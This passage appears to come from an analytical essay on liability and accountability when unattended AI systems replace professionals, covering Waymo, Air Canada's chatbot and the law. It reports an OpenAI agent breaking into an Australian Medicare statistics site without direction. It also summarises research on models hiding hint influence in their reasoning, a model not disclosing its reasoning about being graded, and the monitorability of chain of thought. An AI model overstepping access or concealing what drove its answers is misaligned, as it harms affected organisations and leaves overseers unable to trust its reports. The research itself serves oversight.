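The outcome differs from Tempe partly because a civil jury can divide responsibility by percentages, while a criminal court has to convict or acquit each defendant. Still, if the verdict survives the appeal, *Benavides* shows that a careless human supervisor need not take all the blame.

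### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's cars have no human driver who could share the blame for a crash. Remote staff can give guidance when the software requests it, for example about a blocked lane, but the software does the driving. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November.

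Waymo's researchers explain in earlier papers that they build the human baseline by dividing police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates by the miles people drive there, then adjusting for the streets that Waymo's cars use most. Police never hear about many minor crashes, while Waymo has to report its own to the federal government. The researchers therefore raise the human figure, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

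That correction helps Waymo, but not by much. It multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. If the latest analysis uses the same estimate, then without it Waymo's rate would be

0.18 × 1.47 ≈ 0.26

of the human rate, a reduction of about 74% instead of 82%.

A more serious objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers, teenagers and old cars. A sober adult in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addressed this in a joint study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers in general, and 90% less frequent than for people driving recent models with modern safety features. These percentages are imprecise because the study had only two injury claims against Waymo.

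Outsiders can read Waymo's crash reports but depend on the company for its mileage figures. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reviewed the most serious crashes and concluded that other drivers had caused most of them, often by hitting a stationary Waymo. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that driverless cars have not covered enough miles to show that they save lives, and that a good average safety record does not excuse behaviour that would count as negligent in a human driver.

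### Why deaths are harder to count

Koopman's point about deaths follows from the rule of three. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. Waymo has covered almost that distance, but not without a death. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo's software had done nothing wrong. But the human average includes every death on the road regardless of who caused it, so a fair comparison has to include this one.

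At the average human rate, there would be about three deaths in 270 million miles. With so few deaths, chance strongly affects the count. Over that distance, average drivers would have one death or none about 20% of the time, and a fleet half as deadly would still have three or more almost as often. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Injury crashes provide more data than fatal ones, because American police record roughly 40 of them for every fatal crash. Fewer injury crashes probably mean fewer deaths. But speed makes crashes deadlier, and most of Waymo's miles so far have probably been on city streets, so fewer injuries there may not mean fewer deaths on faster roads.

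Waiting for proof also has a downside. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, a blog post, points out that society lets teenagers drive, although they are among the most dangerous people on the road, because that is how they become safer adult drivers. The comparison is fair as far as learning goes, but a flaw in Waymo's software may be in every car the company operates, whereas a reckless teenager is only one driver.

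### The same mistake in every car

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several of them had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets.

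Nobody was hurt in these incidents, so they do not appear in the injury statistics, but California still acted on them. A person who tried to drive around a police roadblock would also be in trouble, even without hitting anyone.

Driverless cars that run the same software are likely to repeat each other's mistakes, whereas when a tired person misreads a row of cones, the next driver usually gets it right. In late 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars kept passing stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 cases, some after an update meant to solve the problem. By the end of November 2026 the company had issued two more safety recalls on a single day, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops.

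Shared software has an advantage too, since one successful update corrects the whole fleet, while no one can retrain every human driver overnight. But because the cars share software, 270 million miles are not 270 million independent tests. Suppose the software always fails at a certain roadworks layout, which a car meets once in 10 million miles. The fleet would have met it about 27 times, with little effect on the average. If a state then adopted that layout everywhere, the old average would be a poor guide to the next month.

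An LLM that renews prescriptions for thousands of clinics would have the same weakness. Suspending it would be more disruptive than suspending one doctor, whose colleagues can take over the patients, because every clinic that relies on the model would lose the service on the same day.

### What a good record can justify

Waymo achieved its safety record without having to explain each turn of the wheel, and passengers do not ask human taxi drivers for such explanations either. Even if injury crashes are only 74% rarer, that is a good reason to let the cars continue on the streets where they achieved that reduction. It is much weaker evidence for freeways or snow, and an explanation of how the system works would help most in such new conditions. An explanation can also help engineers correct faults. In the Tempe investigation, the data showed that Uber's software kept discarding Herzberg's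 earlier positions, so the company's engineers could fix it.

Driving safety is also unusually easy to measure. A crash is hard to overlook, any harm is usually immediate, and the company has to report the crash. Miles driven provide a common unit for comparison, and decades of police records show how often human drivers crash.

Law has almost no data like this. Nobody counts the AI-assisted filings that were sound, and a lost case, unlike a crash, doesn't show that something went wrong, because one side loses even when both lawyers do excellent work.

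Medicine has better records, but harm can take months to appear, and the illness itself can cause the same harm. Prescription renewals could be the closest match to driving, because they are numerous and fairly similar, and hospitals record admissions. But Utah has no error rate for doctors' renewals, so it lacks a baseline like the one police records provide for Waymo.

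## Who answers when an unattended system does harm

In June 2026, OpenAI asked one of its experimental AI agents to find out how much Australia spends on medicines. The agent broke into a government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had not told it to do that and did not discover the breach for almost two months.

The reported harm was small. The site holds aggregate figures for researchers and is separate from the system that stores patients' records. The agent retrieved some data that was not public, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed personal information or deleted anything. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, then had to investigate and secure the site.

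Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days between the breach on June 18 and its discovery on August 11, and 30 more before OpenAI told the government. The company's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI had billions of test runs to review, which may excuse part of the first 54 days, but the 30 days it then took to tell the government are harder to excuse.

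OpenAI first said that its models had taken "actions we did not intend". It apologised in late September and announced an Australian task force, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports. On October 6 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee, "That should not have happened." He also said the company should have responded better, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Kwon promised that OpenAI would report future incidents immediately.

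In November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. He called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". His government plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review recommended that officials consider compulsory reporting, but its recommendations create no new duty and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

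When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that unauthorised access to restricted data is an offence that requires intent or knowledge. An AI agent has no legal personality and can have neither, so a prosecutor would have to prove that a person or the company had the intent or knowledge. Hattie expects that to be very difficult when an agent does something its operator did not direct or foresee.

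The review suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent" harm. Prosecutors would have to show that a company's model did something harmful and that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Australia already has an offence of this kind for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials.

### A chatbot and a bereavement fare

A Canadian case from 2024 had a clearer outcome. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He did so, but Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the real policy.

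Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why a customer should know that one page was more reliable than another.

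He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. The airline told him nothing about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. That hardly matters, because the result depended on who ran the chatbot. But the tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Moffatt's loss was also easy to prove, because it was the difference between two fares.

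### What people want when they want an answer

Someone who demands accountability may be asking for money, for an admission of fault, for a penalty that will change behaviour, or for an account of what went wrong. The two cases differ on each:

| | Medicare website | Air Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | No reported payment to the government | C$812.02 for the customer |
| Blame | OpenAI apologised, but no court has found it at fault | The tribunal found that the airline had been careless |
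| Discipline | None so far, and the planned regulator does not exist yet | None |
| Explanation | OpenAI described the breach to the agency and testified in parliament, both late | The airline did not explain why the chatbot was wrong |

Stone asks what OpenAI owed the officials who had to deal with the breach. An apology doesn't compensate them for their time. Moffatt received C$812, but an award that small gives a large airline little reason to examine its chatbot. Nobody learned whether other customers had received the same wrong answer.

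Neither case involved professional discipline. A lawyer who signs a filing full of invented citations can be suspended, but neither company needed a licence to operate its AI. Australia's regulator might fill that gap. The public explanation is also incomplete because the government has chosen not to publish its full report, apparently for national security reasons. A more transparent AI would not change that decision.

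### The argument that nobody is responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its usual name, the responsibility gap, in a 2004 article. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee its behaviour and have control over it.
2. A machine that learns from experience ends up following rules that nobody wrote. Its manufacturer and operator can therefore neither foresee nor control everything it does.
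3. The machine is not a moral agent, so it cannot be responsible either.
4. When such a machine does harm that nobody could foresee or control, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines. He concluded that society faces a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Responsibility normally requires only that someone could foresee the general risk, not the specific incident. The owner of an aggressive dog should keep it on a lead even though she cannot predict whom it will bite. OpenAI could not have known that a question about medicine spending would lead an agent to this particular website on June 18. But it could have predicted that an agent with internet access, running without the safeguards of its public models, might sooner or later go somewhere it shouldn't.

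OpenAI also chose what the agent could reach and how closely to watch it, even though it didn't choose each step the agent took. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the company could have prevented the breach by disconnecting the computer from the internet. This is not a general solution, because an agent that cannot go online is less useful.

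Matthias was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning after release. A language model's weights usually stay fixed after release, so its developer can test the same model that customers will use. This weakens his second premise but doesn't refute it, because no test covers more than a tiny sample of what users may type.

His argument seems to work for a narrower class of cases. Suppose a company tests a system thoroughly, limits what it can do, and monitors it, and then a patient dies from an error that no competent engineer would have expected. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. But the same is true when a well-tested drug kills someone through an unknown side effect. People then ask who should look after the family, and they do not usually conclude that the lack of anyone to blame is a flaw in morality.

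### Deny the gap, divide it or fill it

Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards responsibility as a flexible practice that can include new kinds of participants. People can respond to a harmful act by correcting whatever produced it, for instance by retraining or restricting an AI system, without first settling who was guilty. Engineers do roughly this after a failure. Such a correction will not satisfy a bereaved family, because the model loses nothing by being retrained and the family may want a person to admit wrongdoing.

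People want to punish someone for a serious harm, but when an autonomous machine causes it, there may be no suitable target. John Danaher calls this a retribution gap. People may then punish an unsuitable target, such as the nearest employee, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divide the problem into four gaps. A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame. A moral accountability gap exists when the people who build or use a system cannot explain its behavior to those it affects. A public accountability gap exists when officials cannot explain to citizens a decision that relied on such a system. An active responsibility gap exists when nobody sees preventing the harm as part of their job.

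This division is useful because each gap needs a different remedy. Australia's proposed offence would address culpability but would not make a model easier to explain. The gap in active responsibility also matters before anyone gets hurt. Utah promised not to discipline doctors who merely lend their names to AI renewals, so they have little reason to look for errors.

Another response is strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm even if they were not at fault. The keeper of a tiger, for example, pays for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. The same rule could apply to companies that run unattended AI. These companies profit from their systems, can do the most to make them safer, and can spread the cost of compensation across their customers.

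However, strict liability could put a safer system at a financial disadvantage. Suppose that doctors harm 10 in every 100,000 patients, four of them through negligence, and that an AI system harms six. The doctors pay for four injuries because patients can recover damages from them only for negligence, while the company that runs the AI system pays for all six. The company might still be able to compete if its running costs were low enough. Applying the same no-fault rule to both would remove this disadvantage.

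Some people have proposed making AI systems legal persons, like companies, which can own property and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and in 2020 the parliament said that AI systems should not have legal personality. In 2024 Utah banned its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

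A legal person can pay damages only if it owns something. If the operator had to give the system money or insurance, an injured patient's compensation would come from that fund, and lawmakers can require such a fund without making the software a person. Personhood could also make matters worse. It would give an airline the defence that Rivers rejected, that the chatbot was responsible for itself, and the chatbot might have no money to pay damages.

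### A proof that accountability can fail

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to turn the philosophers' debate into mathematics. They define four conditions for sharing out responsibility among the people and AI agents involved in an outcome:

- Anyone who bears a share must have contributed causally to the outcome.
- Nobody's share may exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they knew and did.
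- At least one share must be more than trivial.
- The shares must add up to 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

The proof concerns groups in which influence runs in a loop. A doctor's response changes what the AI recommends next, for example, and the new recommendation influences the doctor. Each AI agent has an autonomy score Λ between 0 and 1. It is the product of two numbers, which measure how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Using the lowest score in the loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga derive that no member can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the loop has n members, their shares can add up to at most n(1 − Λ). For the shares to reach 1, it must be true that

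n(1 − Λ) ≥ 1, or Λ ≤ 1 − 1/n

The limit on the autonomy score is 0.5 for a loop of two and about 0.67 for a loop of three. Above that limit, nobody can share responsibility in a way that meets all the conditions. More transparency helps only if it lowers the score.

The proof also assumes that each AI agent's behaviour is roughly a mixture of following human wishes and acting on its own, that the loop settles into a stable state, and that anyone who affects the outcome has some ability to foresee it. The first assumption is a simplification for a language model, but Tibebu and Shemtaga show that small departures from it weaken the result only slightly.

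Real deployments seem to score well below the limit. The limit is at least 0.5 because a loop has at least two members, so an agent can exceed it only if its supervisor would not approve more than half of its actions. Doctors in Utah disagreed with about 15% of the decisions made by Doctronic's system, counting both renewals and escalations. By that rough measure, the system's score cannot be above 0.15, however independent its beliefs are.

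Tibebu and Shemtaga open their paper with a hospital system that reallocates ventilators against the doctors' instructions, but their simplified model of AI in a hospital scores 0.175, well below their limit of 0.67. A group of trading agents scores 0.62 and crosses the limit only when given more autonomy. All these scores are invented for illustration, and the 3,000 systems in the computer tests were randomly generated. The tests confirm that the mathematics is consistent, as the paper acknowledges, but they don't show that such systems exist.

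The theorem also leaves out some of the least supervised systems, because it requires a loop. OpenAI gave its agent a task, the agent acted, and no person responded until August. Because this case had no loop, the theorem does not apply to it, however autonomous the agent was.

The condition on foresight has a deeper problem. A drunk driver's chance of killing someone on a particular trip is far below 1%, so if he does kill someone, the condition would limit him to less than 1% of the responsibility. The rest would have to go to people who could not foresee the death either, so the shares could not add up to 100%, even though no AI was involved. Most people would say he is fully responsible because he knowingly took an unjustified risk. By that standard, a company that releases a system with a known rate of dangerous errors can also be fully responsible for a particular error it could not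 have predicted.

### What European law will cover

EU countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems that run on a company's own servers, as a product. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive also helps injured people who cannot see how a system works. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only have to show that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the harm.

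Companies can still escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, a defence that resembles Matthias's argument. Member countries may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence should not help a company whose model hallucinates, since people in the industry already know that models do this.

It is less clear whether bad advice counts as a defect. The directive's introductory text excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled under the older directive that bad advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. A chatbot's developer could argue that its answers are information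 too. The injured person could reply that the fault lies in the software that generates the answers, which is a product.

Neither case at the start of this section would qualify for compensation under the directive, even if it happened in Europe next year. Moffatt lost only money, and the directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or personal data. Services Australia could not claim because only individuals can.

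The European Commission proposed a companion law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a company's breach of duty and what its AI did, and it could have covered purely financial losses. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore remain under each country's own law, which may require the injured person to prove how a company's mistake led to the harm, even when the model is hard to interpret.

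### The doctor's double bind

American patients who sue a doctor usually have to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, the level of skill and caution legally required of a professional. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen explained how this standard discourages doctors from following unusual advice from an AI system. A doctor who follows such advice and harms a patient has departed from the standard, while one who rejects advice that was right is protected until relying on AI becomes part of the standard. The safest course is to use AI only to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway, which removes much of its benefit.

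Jurors may not follow this logic exactly. Kevin Tobia and colleagues showed such scenarios to about 2,000 American adults in 2021. Doctors reduced their risk of liability by accepting an AI system's advice to give standard treatment. When the system recommended something unusual, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment.

Unattended operation would free the doctor from this bind, but it would also remove the defendant whose duty to the patient is clearest. In the United States, the doctor is also supposed to pass warnings on to the patient, so the maker of a prescription drug or medical device can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor. If no doctor is involved, a court may well require the company to warn the patient directly and in plain language.

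American courts have also begun to consider whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge allowed claims about defects in the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Wrong medical advice could count as either a design defect or an expressed idea.

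### Insurers step back

A right to compensation is worth little if the defendant cannot pay, so it matters whether the defendant's insurance covers the harm. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. Other insurers have started to sell policies specifically for AI mistakes.

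Insurers have good reason to treat AI differently from people. Suppose that 10,000 clinics each have a 1% chance of a serious claim in a given year. If their doctors make mistakes independently, an insurer can expect about 100 claims, and the actual number will almost always be between 70 and 130. If all the clinics use the same model and a single flaw would affect them all, the insurer can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 10,000 claims in the remaining year. The average is still 100 a year, but an insurer that has saved enough for only 130 claims will go bankrupt in the year the flaw appears.

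When insurers exclude unattended systems, clinics can buy special cover, pay for errors themselves, or keep a person in charge whose ordinary malpractice policy still applies. Insurers may therefore slow the use of unattended systems in medicine more than any regulator does.

### One patient, several routes to compensation

In a hypothetical case, a man in Ohio takes apixaban, a blood thinner. His knee hurts, so he asks his clinic's chatbot, which no doctor supervises, whether he can take ibuprofen. The chatbot says yes. Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in people on blood thinners, and 10 days later he is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. His bills and lost wages come to $30,000.

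He would probably sue the clinic first. *Moffatt* does not bind an American court, but its reasoning fits, since the clinic put the chatbot on its own website and invited patients to trust it. The clinic may say that he ignored the warning on the ibuprofen packet to ask a doctor or pharmacist first, and he can answer that he followed it by asking the clinic. He will need an expert to testify that a competent clinician would have warned him. The clinic may also argue that its terms of use limit its liability, and a court would have to decide whether those terms are valid.

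A claim against an individual doctor looks weaker, because no doctor saw his question. If the clinic had named one as responsible for the chatbot, he could argue that the doctor should have supervised it, but the doctor would reply that the two of them had never met. Even Utah's waiver would not block such a claim.

He could also sue the company that developed the model. In Ohio he would first have to persuade a court that the chatbot is a product and that its answer reveals a design defect. If he lived in Munich and the system had reached the market after December 9, he would not need to prove carelessness. Both the company that built the chatbot and the one that supplied the underlying model could be liable. They would probably argue that the answer was only information.

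Each of these claims faces the same difficulty over causation. Apixaban can cause bleeding by itself. Suppose that two in 100 similar patients bleed without ibuprofen and three in 100 bleed with it. Of every three patients who bleed while taking both, two would have bled anyway. The chance that ibuprofen caused his bleeding is then

(3 − 2)/3 ≈ 33%

Civil courts normally require a probability of more than 50%, so he would lose on these figures alone. Statistics alone could prove his case only if ibuprofen more than doubled the risk. He might do better with evidence about his own body, such as an ulcer of the kind ibuprofen typically causes. The European rules on complex evidence may help him show what went wrong inside the chatbot, but they cannot strengthen the medical link.

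Cost may stop him before any of this. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award, often a third. A third of $30,000 is $10,000, which might not cover the expert witnesses. Moffatt could bring his own claim cheaply because it needed no experts, but a medical claim almost always needs them.

His health insurer would pay most of the hospital bill and might then try to recover the money from the clinic. An insurer that spots the same error in hundreds of patients has a much better reason to sue than any one patient does, but the insurer's lawsuit would not replace his lost wages.

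New Zealand has a public scheme that compensates people for injuries caused by medical treatment, regardless of fault. But it might not cover a patient harmed by an unattended chatbot, because the treatment must be given or directed by a registered health professional. Lawmakers could extend such a scheme to unattended AI, or create a fund like the American one for vaccine injuries, which collects a small tax on each dose. If one prescription renewal or answer in 10,000 led to an injury and the average payment was $50,000, a $5 charge on each one would cover the payments.

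With a compensation fund, an injured person would not have to prove that the system was defective or the company careless, but would still have to show that the advice had probably harmed them. A flat charge of $5, however, would cost careful and careless companies the same. To charge careless companies more, the fund would have to base the charge on each company's record of injuries, which requires someone to trace those injuries back to the advice.

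## Whether a model can explain its own mistakes

A patient who wins compensation for a chatbot's bad advice may still want to know why it told him that ibuprofen was safe. The clinic needs to know too, because it has to decide whether to keep the chatbot. Critics of replacement often argue that nobody can tell them, and that this alone rules language models out. The argument runs as follows:

1. People should trust a person or a machine with a high-stakes role only if somebody can explain its mistakes.
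2. A language model is a black box, so nobody can explain its mistakes.
3. People should therefore not trust a language model with a high-stakes role.

The conclusion follows only if "explain" means the same thing in both premises. An engineer wants to find the cause of a mistake and remove it. A court wants to know whether someone was careless, which may depend more on how the company tested the model than on what happened inside it. A patient may only want to know whether the chatbot took his blood thinner into account. A court could therefore have enough evidence to decide whether someone was careless even if the model is too opaque for an engineer to find the cause of the mistake.

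### Asking the model

The easiest way to get an explanation of a mistake is to ask the model for one. Most current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text explains a mistake only if it accurately describes how the model produced the answer.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's explanation of its answer often omits what influenced that answer. They gave GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and in one version the correct answer to every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and their explanations gave other reasons. One question was whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting from outside "the eighteen" was plausible. The model answered yes when the examples lacked the pattern, explaining that football has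 an 18-yard box. When every example's answer was (A), it answered no, and its explanation attributed the phrase to American football or golf. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the idea in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with one. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, an answer key hidden in the question's formatting, and what looked like leaked grading code. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint, and they corrected for switches expected by chance. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning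 that omitted the hint was longer on average, so length does not indicate that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

Young ran the test on 12 open models and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. However, the results depend heavily on which model judges the reasoning. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a rerun on thirty models including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, could not reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 figures. When an older Claude model judged R1's reasoning, the result was close to the published one, but a newer judge rated the same text far more faithful. In another test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

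In the rerun, all thirty models mentioned wrong hints more often than correct ones, so the reasoning is more likely to reveal a hint's influence when the hint led to a mistake. But the newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them. For many of the newest models, outsiders can read only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full text mentioned.

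The results are worse for the final answer, which is usually all a patient or client reads. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven leading models on questions that came with a user's suggested answer. Each model had to end by naming any information its answer depended on. To find out whether the suggestion had mattered, the researchers asked each question four more times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats.

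Nine of the models named influential suggestions in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 55% of cases, but also blamed 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Averaging its success on the two kinds of case gives

(0.55 + 0.77) / 2 = 0.66

which was the best score of the eleven. Guessing at random would score 0.50.

This matters for people like Graciela Dela Torre, who reportedly turned to ChatGPT for a second opinion on her lawyer. She had no way to tell whether its reply was an independent opinion or merely repeated her own suspicion. Training can help. When Zhou and colleagues trained four small open models on examples labelled by the removal test, the models' scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training a model to mention the influence in its reasoning did not help, because the final answer still left it out.

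One objection to all these tests is that an explanation can be true without being complete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. A doctor who hears a colleague's guess and then confirms it with a blood test can fairly cite the test alone. But the objection doesn't apply to a model that switches to a wrong answer because of a hint and then invents an argument for it. That argument hides the model's reliance on the hint, which is what an engineer would need to fix.

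### Reasoning that has to be written down

The tests used hints that a model could follow without working anything out. Researchers at Google DeepMind suggested in 2025 that a model would have difficulty hiding its use of harder hints. If a model can't work something out in a single pass through its network, it has to write down the steps, where a reader can see them.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested this on eleven models. It measured how often a model followed a hint without disclosing it, minus how often the model chose the same answer with no hint. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 38 percentage points with simple hints and 5 points with hints that required a calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints, but it almost always disclosed them. The pattern held for most of the models, although one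 Qwen model had a difference of 17 points even with harder hints.

In medicine, this suggests that a model's written reasoning records a long dose calculation fairly well but a snap judgement poorly, such as treating a patient's pain as less serious because of how she writes. As models improve, they can also do more without writing out the steps. Most of the eleven models needed to write out the steps to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 could nearly always do it without them. Dhoot and colleagues could not tell whether models ignored the harder hints because they couldn't decode them or because writing out the steps made them less willing to cheat.

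A model's written reasoning may also become less useful. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the reasoning of its Mythos 5 model was somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. It also found that the model did not always write out its reasoning about being graded. Anthropic could detect this only because it had ways to examine the model's internal workings besides reading its written reasoning.

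### Looking inside the model

Researchers can follow parts of a language model's computation, although the model contains no short rule like the one engineers read and rewrote in the 737 MAX's software. They first train a second network to describe the model's internal activity in terms of features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a city or a disease. For a single prompt, they then map which features activated which others as the model produced its answer. Finally, they suppress a feature in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the map predicts.

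Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum. Another worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens.

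The model described the method that schoolbooks teach, which is presumably also the most common one in its training text. *How a LLM thinks*, a blog post about the research, calls this a lack of metacognition. The false account did no harm here, because both methods give 95. But if the sum had been wrong, an engineer who believed the model would have looked for a carrying mistake that it hadn't made.

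Tracing has also explained some errors. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found features that by default lead the model to answer "I don't know". Other features suppress this default when a name is familiar to the model. Asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The tracing suggested that his name was familiar enough to switch off the default, although the model could not recall any of his papers. A familiar-looking case name might well lead to a false citation in the same way.

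The researchers also gave the model a medical prompt, which described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt had not named, were active as it produced this answer. When the researchers suppressed them, the model suggested a different symptom. This is better evidence that the model had considered the right disease than its own explanation would be.

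The method covers only a small part of what a model does. In 2025 the researchers got a satisfying map for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and understanding a map took hours even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Anthropic wrote that it did not understand how its models do most of what they do. Coverage has probably grown since. The company now uses such methods in safety assessments, and reports that features inside Mythos 5 marked certain reckless actions as wrong while the model was taking them. But that analysis covered selected episodes, and a patient's file or a lawsuit can run to thousands of pages.

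Outside experts may also lack access to the model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes tools that outsiders can use to map the internal workings of open models, whose weights anyone can download. But an expert witness would need the developer's cooperation or a court order to examine a closed model.

### What logs and repeated runs can show

An investigator can learn a great deal without examining the model's internals. A full log records the prompt, the documents the search returned, the programs the model ran, the model's version and its answer. In *Mata*, the judge was able to work out from a saved chat where six nonexistent cases came from. An investigator can also use a log to distinguish failures that look the same to the patient. For example, it can show that a wrong dose came from the clinic's database, in which case the model may not have made a mistake.

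A log shows what happened but often not why. To find out why, the investigator can change one thing, run the model again and compare the results. Suppose the man in Ohio told the chatbot about his apixaban in his first message and asked about ibuprofen twenty messages later. The investigator reruns the conversation 500 times, and the model calls ibuprofen safe in 60 of them. She then mentions apixaban again in the last message and runs it another 500 times, and the model calls ibuprofen safe only twice. The difference is far too large to be chance. She still can't say which weights were responsible, but she knows what triggers the error, how often it happens and one way to make it rarer. The clinic could have its software add the patient's list of medicines to every question.

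The number of runs matters, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model would give the suggested answer half the time anyway. In four runs without the suggestion, the chance that it gives that answer at most once is

(1 + 4) / 2⁴ = 5/16 ≈ 31%

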